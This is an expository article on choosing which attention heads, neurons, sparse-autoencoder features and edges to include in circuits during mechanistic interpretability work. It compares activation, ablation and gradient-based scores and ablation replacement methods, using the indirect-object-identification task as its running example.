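# Criteria for selecting important features and components in circuit discovery

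## What a circuit is and what has to be chosen

Circuit discovery is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and looks for the small part of the network, called the circuit, that produces it. Most automated methods score each piece of the network for importance and keep the highest-scoring pieces, so the circuit they find depends on how importance is defined.

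### The transformer as a graph

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by an MLP block, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into logits, one number per token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token.

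Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed the picture of this process that circuit research now uses. Each position carries a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's own vector. Every head and every MLP block reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. In symbols, r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i, where r_i is the stream after layer i, a_i is the summed output of that layer's heads and m_i is the output of its MLP block. Because components only ever add to the sum, what a head in layer 2 adds is still there for a head in layer 9 to read directly. (Before each read, a normalisation layer divides the stream by a measure of its size.)

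One can treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from each component to every later one that can receive its output, including those many layers away. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which with the MLP blocks makes 156 components. Each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which set where it attends, and a value, which sets what it copies. Counting the edges into each input separately gives about 32,000 edges. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran a search algorithm over this graph and kept 68 edges for a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

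A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for one behaviour, but this definition doesn't specify how well it must do so or by what test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the word for any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that the result varies with the graph, the selection method and the test. They extracted 75 circuits from five models on a simple copying task and found that circuits with different edges did the same job. It is therefore safer to speak of "a circuit" for a behaviour than "the circuit".

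### Components, neurons, features and edges

Heads and whole MLP blocks are the coarsest units in common use, and "component" will mean either one. An MLP block expands its input into a longer hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a "down-projection" matrix to get back to the width of the stream. A neuron is a finer unit, a single coordinate of that hidden layer before the down-projection.

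Taking neurons before rather than after the down-projection can greatly affect circuit size. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the block's output, after the down-projection. When they used the hidden layer instead, circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which gives those coordinates a special status that the output's axes lack. The term "neuron" can be confusing because some papers use it for any coordinate of any hidden vector.

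Features are units that researchers add to the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. It computes f = g(W(x − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned and g is usually a function that sets negative values to zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and most entries are zero on any given token. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argue for using features instead of heads and neurons. They say heads and neurons make poor building blocks for an explanation because they are polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. But researchers have to train the autoencoder first, and it reconstructs x imperfectly, leaving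 an error term that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues also found that, with a good scoring method, neuron circuits are about as small as feature circuits.

The last kind of unit is the edge. Keeping a node keeps all its outgoing connections, while keeping an edge keeps only one. Makou and colleagues tested circuits that an algorithm had specified edge by edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing edge of the chosen nodes than when they kept only the chosen edges.

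The choice of unit greatly changes the size of the search. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models, which have between 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers with 32 heads and one MLP block each). The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. At the low end of each range, a circuit made of the top 10% of units contains 23 components or more than 22,000 neurons.

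The choice of unit also changes the findings. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each prompt and measured the share of each circuit made up of units that recur in at least half of the task's prompts. With one gradient-based score, the median share was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. But the component circuits were hardly specific to their task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did, compared with 29.4 points more for neuron circuits.

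Researchers can also split units by token position, treating the same head at two positions as two nodes. This makes circuit sizes hard to compare when they are given as percentages. The best-known circuit has 26 heads, which is 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small but 1.1% of its head-position pairs.

### The running example: a prompt, its counterfactual and a metric

That circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Its task, indirect object identification (IOI), has become the standard test case. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. According to Wang and colleagues, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies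 the remaining name to the output.

Most of what a model does with this prompt is unrelated to choosing between Mary and John, including handling English grammar and predicting that a noun comes next. To separate the behaviour from this background, researchers pair the clean prompt with a counterfactual input (or corrupted input), a matched prompt that changes the answer and as little else as possible. For example, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", which should continue with "John". A unit that has the same activation on both prompts cannot explain why the answers differ.

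Another option is to use a third name, "Bob gave an apple to", so that no name repeats and neither Mary nor John is the right answer. The choice between these counterfactuals affects which components are included in the circuit. For example, a unit that detects only whether some name has occurred twice has the same activation on the clean prompt and the swapped one, so comparing those two misses it, but comparing the clean prompt with the Bob version reveals it. Wang and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names for this reason. Papers use different counterfactuals for the task they all call IOI. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), supplies eight counterfactuals for each IOI prompt and uses the third-name version to compare circuits, while Li and Subramani use the swap.

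The metric is the single number that measures the behaviour. For IOI it is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56, a difference at which "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". A unit that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference, so this metric doesn't measure how much the unit helps the model predict a name rather than another word. Li and Subramani instead score units by the log-probability of the right answer, which such a unit increases by making "Mary" more probable relative to words that aren't names.

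So the counterfactual and the metric partly define the task, as Mueller and colleagues also argue. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, extend the argument to ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with another value, such as zero or an average. Whether the IOI circuit includes the components for producing a name at all depends on the replacement value. We therefore can't say which units perform IOI until we have chosen the counterfactual, the metric and the replacement value.

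### Measuring how much of the behaviour a circuit keeps

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and read off the metric again. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m(model) is the metric for the intact model, m(circuit) is the metric after ablating every unit outside the circuit, and m(empty) is the metric after ablating every unit. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the intact model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.9 for the candidate circuit, then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. The candidate circuit therefore recovers 80% of the difference between the empty circuit and the intact model.

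A score of 1 means that the circuit and the model have the same logit difference, and 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one. f can also fall below 0 or above 1. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the right name. In the example, a circuit that leaves out such heads can have a logit difference of, say, 4.1, which gives f = 1.2. It then describes the model less accurately because it does the task better than the model does.

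Figures from different papers may not measure the same thing. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. They divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's, without subtracting the baseline of an empty circuit. When Miller and colleagues retested the circuit by ablating edges instead of nodes, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%.

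The result also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's score by the model's. If the model scores 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.5, and the empty baseline is zero, averaging first gives 2.25/2.25, a perfect 1. Dividing first gives 0.75 and 3, which average to almost 1.9. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides misses on individual prompts when they cancel out. Miller and colleagues measured scores in the tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts.

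Faithfulness also means little without the size of the circuit, because the whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself. The goal is a high score with few units. For example, Arora and colleagues came close to f = 1 on subject-verb agreement with roughly 200 neurons.

### Scoring, then selecting

Conmy and colleagues describe the procedure that circuit researchers had settled on by 2023. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts, a metric and the kind of unit, then run repeated experiments to remove the units the behaviour does not need. Automated methods take over this last step. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition between such methods, divides the typical procedure into scoring every unit and then selecting the subset that forms the circuit. The simplest version, described in Atkinson and Prakash's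 course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2024), is to score all the edges, sort them and keep the top k.

Some methods combine the two stages, scoring and selection. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time and removing it immediately if its effect falls below a threshold. An edge's score therefore depends on which edges have already been removed. The distinction is still useful, because a bad circuit can result from bad scores or from a bad selection rule applied to good scores.

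The scores fall into three families. Activation scores rank a unit by how strongly it responds to the prompts. Removal scores rank a unit by how much the metric changes when the unit's activation is overwritten. Gradient scores estimate that change without overwriting the activation, usually by multiplying the difference in the unit's activation between the two prompts by the slope of the metric with respect to that activation.

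Much of the interest in gradients comes from the compute they save. Testing each neuron by removal takes one run of the model per neuron, or up to 350,208 runs for a single prompt in the models of Li and Subramani, whereas a gradient method scores all of them in a handful of runs. The families also differ more fundamentally in what it means for a unit to matter.

An attention head might add the same large vector to the residual stream whenever a name should come next, on both the clean prompt and its counterfactual. An activation score would rank this head near the top. A removal score that swaps in the counterfactual activation would be exactly zero because the swap changes nothing, and a gradient score computed from the same pair of prompts would also be zero. But if the head's output were replaced with zeros, the model might no longer produce a name at all.

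## Choosing units by how strongly they activate

The simplest way to score a unit is to record its activation while the model runs on a set of prompts, without changing anything inside the model. Researchers then rank units by how active they are, or by how closely their activity follows the behaviour being studied.

### The scores

Suppose a unit has activations a_1, ..., a_N on N prompts, and the numbers y_1, ..., y_N measure the behaviour on the same prompts. Each y can be a label (1 if the prompt shows the behaviour, 0 if it doesn't) or the metric itself. The table defines six common scores, and its last column gives their values for a unit whose activations are 0, 0, 2 and 6 on four prompts with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1.

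| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | (a_1 + ... + a_N) / N | 2 |
| Maximum activation | the largest a_i | 6 |
| Firing frequency | share of prompts (or tokens) with a_i > 0 | 0.5 |
| Difference of class means | mean of a where y = 1, minus mean of a where y = 0 | 4 |
| Correlation | cov(a, y) / (sd(a) · sd(y)) | 0.82 |
| Linear-probe coefficient | cov(a, y) / var(a) | 0.17 |

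A linear probe is a regression that predicts the behaviour from activations. The probe in the table uses only one unit's activation, and its coefficient is the slope of the fitted line. With 0/1 labels, the difference of class means equals cov(a, y) / var(y), so the last three scores share a numerator and always have the same sign. They can still rank units differently. For example, the probe coefficient divides by var(a), which makes it large for a unit that barely varies, such as a feature that rarely fires.

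Researchers can also fit one probe to a whole activation vector x, predicting y from w · x, and score each feature by |w · d|, where d is the feature's direction. This score is higher for features that point the same way as the probe, even if they never activate on the prompts being studied.

These scores are attractive because they need only forward passes, and one pass per prompt records every unit at once. They also don't need a counterfactual input, which is easy to write for IOI but hard for a behaviour such as flattery. Mean and maximum activation work for neurons as well as features, usually with absolute values because a neuron's activation can be negative. Firing frequency suits features better, since their activations are exactly zero on most tokens. (The size of an activation also depends on an arbitrary scale: doubling a feature's activation and halving its direction leaves the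 model's output unchanged.)

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet mainly by finding those most active on a chosen prompt. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was one for that bridge, followed by one for the word "bridge" in several languages. But the most active features often tracked punctuation or syntax, so they kept only features that were active on every prompt in a related set and inactive on contrasting prompts. This filter is a rough version of the difference of class means.

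Correlational scores are common in steering research, where a feature's activation is raised to push the output towards a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes the usual selection procedure as computing a statistical association between each feature and the behaviour, then taking the top k features. Across several steering methods and tasks, the features selected this way were not the most effective. Features whose directions were similar to a probe's direction for the behaviour often steered about as well as the top k.

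### Why an active unit may have little influence

Setting a unit's activation a to zero changes the metric by roughly −a · g, where g is the slope of the metric with respect to that activation. An activation score measures only a. For example, a feature with activation 20 and slope 0.01 contributes about 0.2 to the logit difference, while a feature with activation 0.5 and slope 2 contributes about 1. Ranking by activation puts the first feature far ahead, although removing the second would change the logit difference about five times as much.

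The slope can be close to zero because later layers do not use what the unit represents. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun et al., 2026) gives a simple proof for networks whose neurons set negative values to zero. Two kinds of input may have clearly separate activations at one layer, but a large negative bias in a later layer can set every neuron there to zero for both. The output then cannot depend on the difference, even though a probe at the earlier layer would detect it perfectly.

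Something similar happens in a real model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the same 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, |w · d|, and by the average size of the slope g for the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, though this is well above the 0.6 expected by chance.

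Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Sets of the same sizes that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random sets 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more than removing the shared features did, so the probe relied on features that the model mostly didn't use.

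The same experiment also gives a reason to consider activation. Removing 16 features selected by combining alignment with activation flipped 17.6% of answers, while removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped only 6.1%. Alignment alone can select features that are inactive on the prompts, and removing those has no effect.

### Most active against most influential

Templeton and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Sonnet completes with "Sacramento". They set each active feature in the middle layer to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the difference between the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" changed. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look like steps toward the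 answer.

Ranking by activation would have placed most of these steps far down the list. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, the California feature the 97th and the Los Angeles feature the 162nd. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution (activation times slope). The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the features with the largest effects revealed no such intermediate steps.

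Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, ran a larger test using questions about short passages. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly and ranked features at layer 9 by mean activation over the prompt. They also ranked them with a method they call GradSAE, which multiplies each activation by the gradient of the answer's score before averaging. They then set the top-ranked features to zero and counted how many answers still matched exactly.

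| Features set to zero | Ranked by mean activation | Ranked by activation × slope |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% still correct | 80.5% still correct |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The two sets of about 51 features shared only 18% of their members. The difference was larger in deeper layers. Zeroing sets chosen by the same rule left 74% of answers correct at layer 20 and 70% at layer 31 when the researchers ranked features by activation, but 9% and 7% when they included the slope. With an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, zeroing the sets ranked with the slope again left fewer answers correct, but the gap was smaller.

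The test favours the gradient method, since activation times slope directly estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero. But Shu and colleagues also found a more basic problem with mean activation. When they asked two questions about the same passage, the top features by mean activation overlapped by 90% between the questions, compared with 50% for the gradient method. Mean activation therefore mostly identified features tied to the passage, and its selection depended little on which question the model was answering.

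*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that the features with the highest scores averaged over a large dataset are usually inactive in any given sentence. A ranking by average score is therefore a poor guide to which features produced a particular answer.

Firing frequency is no more reliable, and its correlation with influence can be positive or negative depending on the autoencoder's design. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares how often features fire with whether they count as causal, across 20 autoencoders of four designs. In three designs, features that fired rarely were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In the fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, the correlation was +0.74. Dropping features that rarely fire would therefore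 help with one kind of autoencoder but discard useful features with another.

### Input features and output features

One reason for the mismatch is that many features mainly detect something in the prompt, while others mainly promote certain output tokens. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) introduces a score for each role. Both scores start from the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to logits directly to a feature's direction. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if no later layer changed its effect.

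The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the resulting prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute (1 − r/V) · p and subtract the same quantity computed without the amplification.

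A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2, for example, was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had little effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about hair.

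Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored highly on both. Someone who reads the examples that most activate a feature will therefore understand an early feature well, but may learn little about what a late feature does.

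Filtering out features with low output scores also improved steering. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, over the results that the benchmark's creators published. When Arad and colleagues reran the unfiltered features, they got higher scores than the published ones. Compared with this rerun, filtering alone raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20, a factor of about 1.9, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31, a factor of about 1.2.

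A low output score isn't enough reason to exclude a feature from a circuit. An early feature that detects a repeated name may promote no particular token, but a later head may depend on it to distinguish "Mary" from "John". The output score measures how useful a feature is for steering towards a concept, while membership in a circuit depends on how removing the feature affects the metric.

### What correlation with the behaviour leaves open

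A probe coefficient may not predict the effect of an intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a small example to show why adding 1 to an activation may not add 1 to the output, even when the coefficient is 1.

Suppose the activation is H = (X, X), where both coordinates always hold the same number X, which varies between prompts. The rest of the model computes F(x) = x₂, the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate has the coefficient cov(X, X) / var(X) = 1, because the output equals X on every prompt. It predicts that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the output by 1. But F doesn't use the first coordinate, so the true effect is 0. The gradient of F is (0, 1), which correctly gives an effect of 0 for the first coordinate.

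The two coordinates have identical activations on every prompt, so every activation score, including those in the first table, gives them the same value, even though one determines the output and the other has no effect on it. Something similar can happen when an autoencoder spreads one concept over several features that tend to fire together.

Guo and colleagues generalise the example into what they call a non-identification result. Activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts show how the output changes along the directions in which the activations vary, but not along other directions. Suppose two prompts have activations p and q, and v is a unit vector perpendicular to p − q. Adding t · v · (x − p) to the function F leaves both recorded outputs unchanged for any number t, but adds t to the effect of a step of length 1 along v. The same records are therefore compatible with any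 effect, positive or negative. A score that uses only activations and outputs cannot determine the effect of an intervention unless the intervention stays within the directions already observed or one assumes more about F.

In their experiments, over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. Almost any edit would have done so, because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time in spaces with at least 768 dimensions. The result also applies only to what can be learned from the records alone. A researcher who has the model's weights can compute the gradient and avoid the problem.

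#### Three sources of error

The quantity Guo and colleagues want to know is the average over prompts of the edit multiplied by the gradient, which they call the intervention attribution. (Attribution patching estimates the same kind of quantity.) They prove that the error of the probe's prediction splits exactly into three terms:

probe prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

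The Stein residual arises when the output is nonlinear in the unit, because the probe fits one straight line across all prompts while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. The omitted-variable term arises when the unit varies together with something else that affects the output, as in H = (X, X). The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation, where the size of the edit differs between prompts. If a feature is most active on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it, multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives the wrong answer.

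The paper gives a small example of each. The table adds the actual average change in F when one makes the edit.

| Values of H, equally likely | F(x) | Edit | Probe predicts | Attribution | Actual change | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| (X, X), for any varying X | x2 | add 1 to first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 | omitted variable |
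| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | edit-gradient covariance |

In the last row, the probe happens to be right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. Attribution assumes that the slope stays the same during the edit, which is reasonable for a small edit but not for one that takes x from 2 to 0. So experiments are needed to determine whether attribution is the better guide in practice.

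#### The gap in four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. They used eleven tasks, including IOI, country capitals and two-digit subtraction, and measured the log-probability of the right answer. They selected candidate features with FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by how much they help predict the output while accounting for correlations between features. Like the simpler scores, FDFI uses only activations and outputs.

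For the median feature, the attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe coefficient, depending on the model. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term had medians between 41% and 92% of the coefficient. Noise in the coefficients doesn't explain the gap between attribution and coefficient, because in 20,000 simulations in which the true coefficient equalled the attribution, the median ratio was never as low as the observed one.

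The researchers then compared both predictions with the effects of real interventions. They first selected the features with the largest probe coefficients and steered each by a small amount. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases and was almost exactly the right size. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

They also set single features to zero, which is closer to what circuit discovery does. The gradient prediction had the same sign as the real effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing because it read only the last token position. Many features fire only at earlier positions, so the probe predicted no change for them, which the researchers counted as an error.

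A fairer comparison would let the probe read every position. Guo and colleagues tried this by averaging each feature over the prompt, and the probe then almost never missed an edit entirely. It still overstated the attribution several times, and it had the opposite sign for 16% to 54% of features. The choice of position therefore explains part of the low sign agreement, but reading more positions doesn't make the coefficient a good estimate of the effect.

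#### Choosing features with each score

The difference also affects which features a researcher would select. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues used each rule to choose up to ten features per task from one set of prompts, then set those features to zero on other prompts.

| Rule compared with attribution | Combinations in which attribution's set had the larger effect |
|---|---|
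| Correlation | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 28 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 28 of 28 |
| Difference of class means | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 |

The comparison with FDFI is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero when the researchers allow for variation between tasks. The design also favors attribution somewhat, because the attribution rule picked the set with the largest combined effect, so its members tended to push the output the same way. The other rules ignored direction and could choose features that cancelled each other out. Even so, the probe-coefficient sets had almost no effect, averaging at most 0.03 standard deviations of the log-probability, compared with 0.31 to 2.17 for the attribution sets.

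For example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting FDFI's first-ranked feature to zero raised this only to 0.353, while zeroing the feature it ranked 23rd of 39 raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. The first feature was more active, which made the edit to it four times as large, but removing it had a smaller effect. An estimate from one backward pass closely matched both changes. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better on the task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

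These experiments cover one layer of each model, and the Llama results rest on only 23 combinations of feature and task. The gradient's advantage also shrinks as interventions get larger. When the researchers steered a feature by its maximum observed activation, the attribution was wrong by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected features. At five times that amount, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. Attribution still tended to be closer than the probe coefficient, but neither can replace running the intervention at this scale.

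### Activation scores as a first filter

Guo and colleagues still consider activation-based scores useful for finding candidate features, but they object to treating a high score as evidence about what an intervention would do. Templeton and colleagues similarly used activations to find features related to a topic, and attribution to find the features behind a particular completion.

Activity works well as a filter because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. On a typical token, this filter rules out nearly all the features in a large dictionary. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) builds its candidate pool for IOI from the features active at the relevant token positions, then ranks them by attribution patching.

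An activation filter should keep every active unit. In the Kobe Bryant example, a shortlist of the 50 most active features would have excluded the Lakers, California and Los Angeles features. When the replacement values come from a counterfactual input, the filter should also keep features that are active only on that input. For example, a feature that fires only when no name repeats is inactive on "John gave an apple to" and active on "Bob gave an apple to". Copying its activation from the second prompt into the first could change the answer, but a filter applied only to the first prompt would already have discarded it.

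Saving compute is a weaker reason to use activation scores alone, because gradient scores also take little compute. Activation scores have a clearer advantage when researchers have labelled examples of a behaviour but can't express it as a single number computed from the model's output. Without that number, they have nothing to take a gradient of, so the difference in mean activation between classes may be the best available starting point.

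## Choosing units by removing or replacing them

To compute an ablation score, researchers overwrite one unit's activation during a run, recompute everything after it, and record how much the metric changes. Activation scores require no such intervention because they are measured while the model runs normally.

### The ablation score

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give a formal definition for activation patching. Let m(x) be the metric on prompt x, let x' be the counterfactual input, and let u(x') be the activation of unit u on that input. The effect of patching u is

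I(u; x, x') = m(x with u set to u(x')) − m(x)

A negative effect means the unit was helping, since the metric fell without it. The unit's score is the absolute value of the average effect over many prompt pairs. Because the averaging comes first, a unit that raises the metric by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores zero. Taking absolute values first would give it a score of 1.

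For other kinds of ablation, a different replacement value takes the place of u(x').

### What to put in the unit's place

Suppose a unit's activation a is 6 on prompts where "Mary" is the right answer and 4 on prompts where "John" is. The rest of the model computes the logit difference, Mary minus John, as a − 5. The logit difference on a Mary prompt is therefore 1, and the effect of ablating the unit depends heavily on the value that replaces a.

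| Replacement | Value of a | New metric | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | −6 |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Value on the counterfactual (John) prompt | 4 | −1 | −2 |

Zero ablation measures the effect of the unit's whole output, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Most of the −6 comes from removing the constant 5, which is unrelated to which name is right. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results on IOI, perhaps because later components rely on a unit's average activation as if it were a fixed bias. Without that average, those components receive inputs unlike any they had in training. (Zero is less arbitrary for a feature, since features are usually zero.) Zeroing many units at once is also likely to damage the model, whichever units they are. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit they zeroed with a random set containing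 the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a unit's output and measures the effect of deviations from its average. The result depends on which prompts go into the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over their prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, so that the replacement would still fit the grammar at each position.

Mean ablation can set a unit to a value that it never takes. Makou and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre. This can also happen with a single number. Suppose a unit's activation a is 1 or −1 equally often, and the rest of the model computes a². The metric is then 1 on every prompt, whichever value the unit has. Yet mean ablation sets a to 0 and the metric drops to 0, which makes the unit look important.

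Counterfactual ablation, or activation patching, measures only the effect of what differs between two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which should continue with "Rome". Patching in activations from an Italian translation locates units that track the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates units that track the landmark. The replacement also adds information from the other prompt. In the table, its effect is twice that of replacing with the mean because the value 4 removes the evidence for "Mary" and adds evidence for "John". A looser variant, resample ablation, copies the value from a randomly chosen prompt of the same task, so it doesn't require matched pairs.

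Researchers can also avoid writing a second prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the key tokens, which spoils the model's answer. They then put back one unit's original activation and measure how much this restores the answer. The method is sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than the original work used, the model can still produce the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

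#### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a unit. Deletion is the loss of what the unit conveyed about the prompt. Spoofing is the addition of misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. They argue that a unit's importance should reflect only deletion.

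Their method replaces the activation with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with u set to a, intact model)

Here L is a loss that measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random, as in resampling, its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, so it can't be lower than the loss for the best one. Any additional loss from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. In the a² example, the best constant is 1 or −1, and the loss is correctly zero.

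On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 18% of its loss under resampling and 33% of its loss under mean ablation. So spoofing accounted for most of the loss under the usual methods, even resampling, where every replacement is a real activation.

Optimal ablation's lower losses follow partly from its definition, since it minimizes loss, so the component rankings are more informative. Its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. This supports using optimal ablation for tasks with no natural counterfactual, provided one accepts counterfactual ablation as the standard.

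Learning the constants takes extra compute. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues start each constant at the unit's mean and run up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent. Like the mean, a learned constant can preserve anything that is the same on all the task's prompts, such as a general bias towards predicting names.

#### Real activations in unreal combinations

Copying a value from a real prompt can still produce an unrealistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with two neurons whose joint activations always lie in a disc of radius r. With the disc's centre as the origin, one prompt gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second gives (r, r). Each value is normal on its own, but this point is about 1.4r from the centre,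 outside the disc, so the two never occur together. They prove that the same problem arises for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

An abnormal state doesn't undermine most conclusions if the abnormal part has no effect on later layers. It is a bigger problem if the state activates a pathway that is inactive on real prompts, because that pathway may produce the change in output that the researcher hoped to see. Grant and colleagues measured abnormal states under three common kinds of intervention, but they stress that these states alone don't make the conclusions drawn from the interventions wrong.

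*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes the stricter requirement that a circuit stay faithful over a continuous range of replacement values, and uses formal verification to check that circuits meet it.

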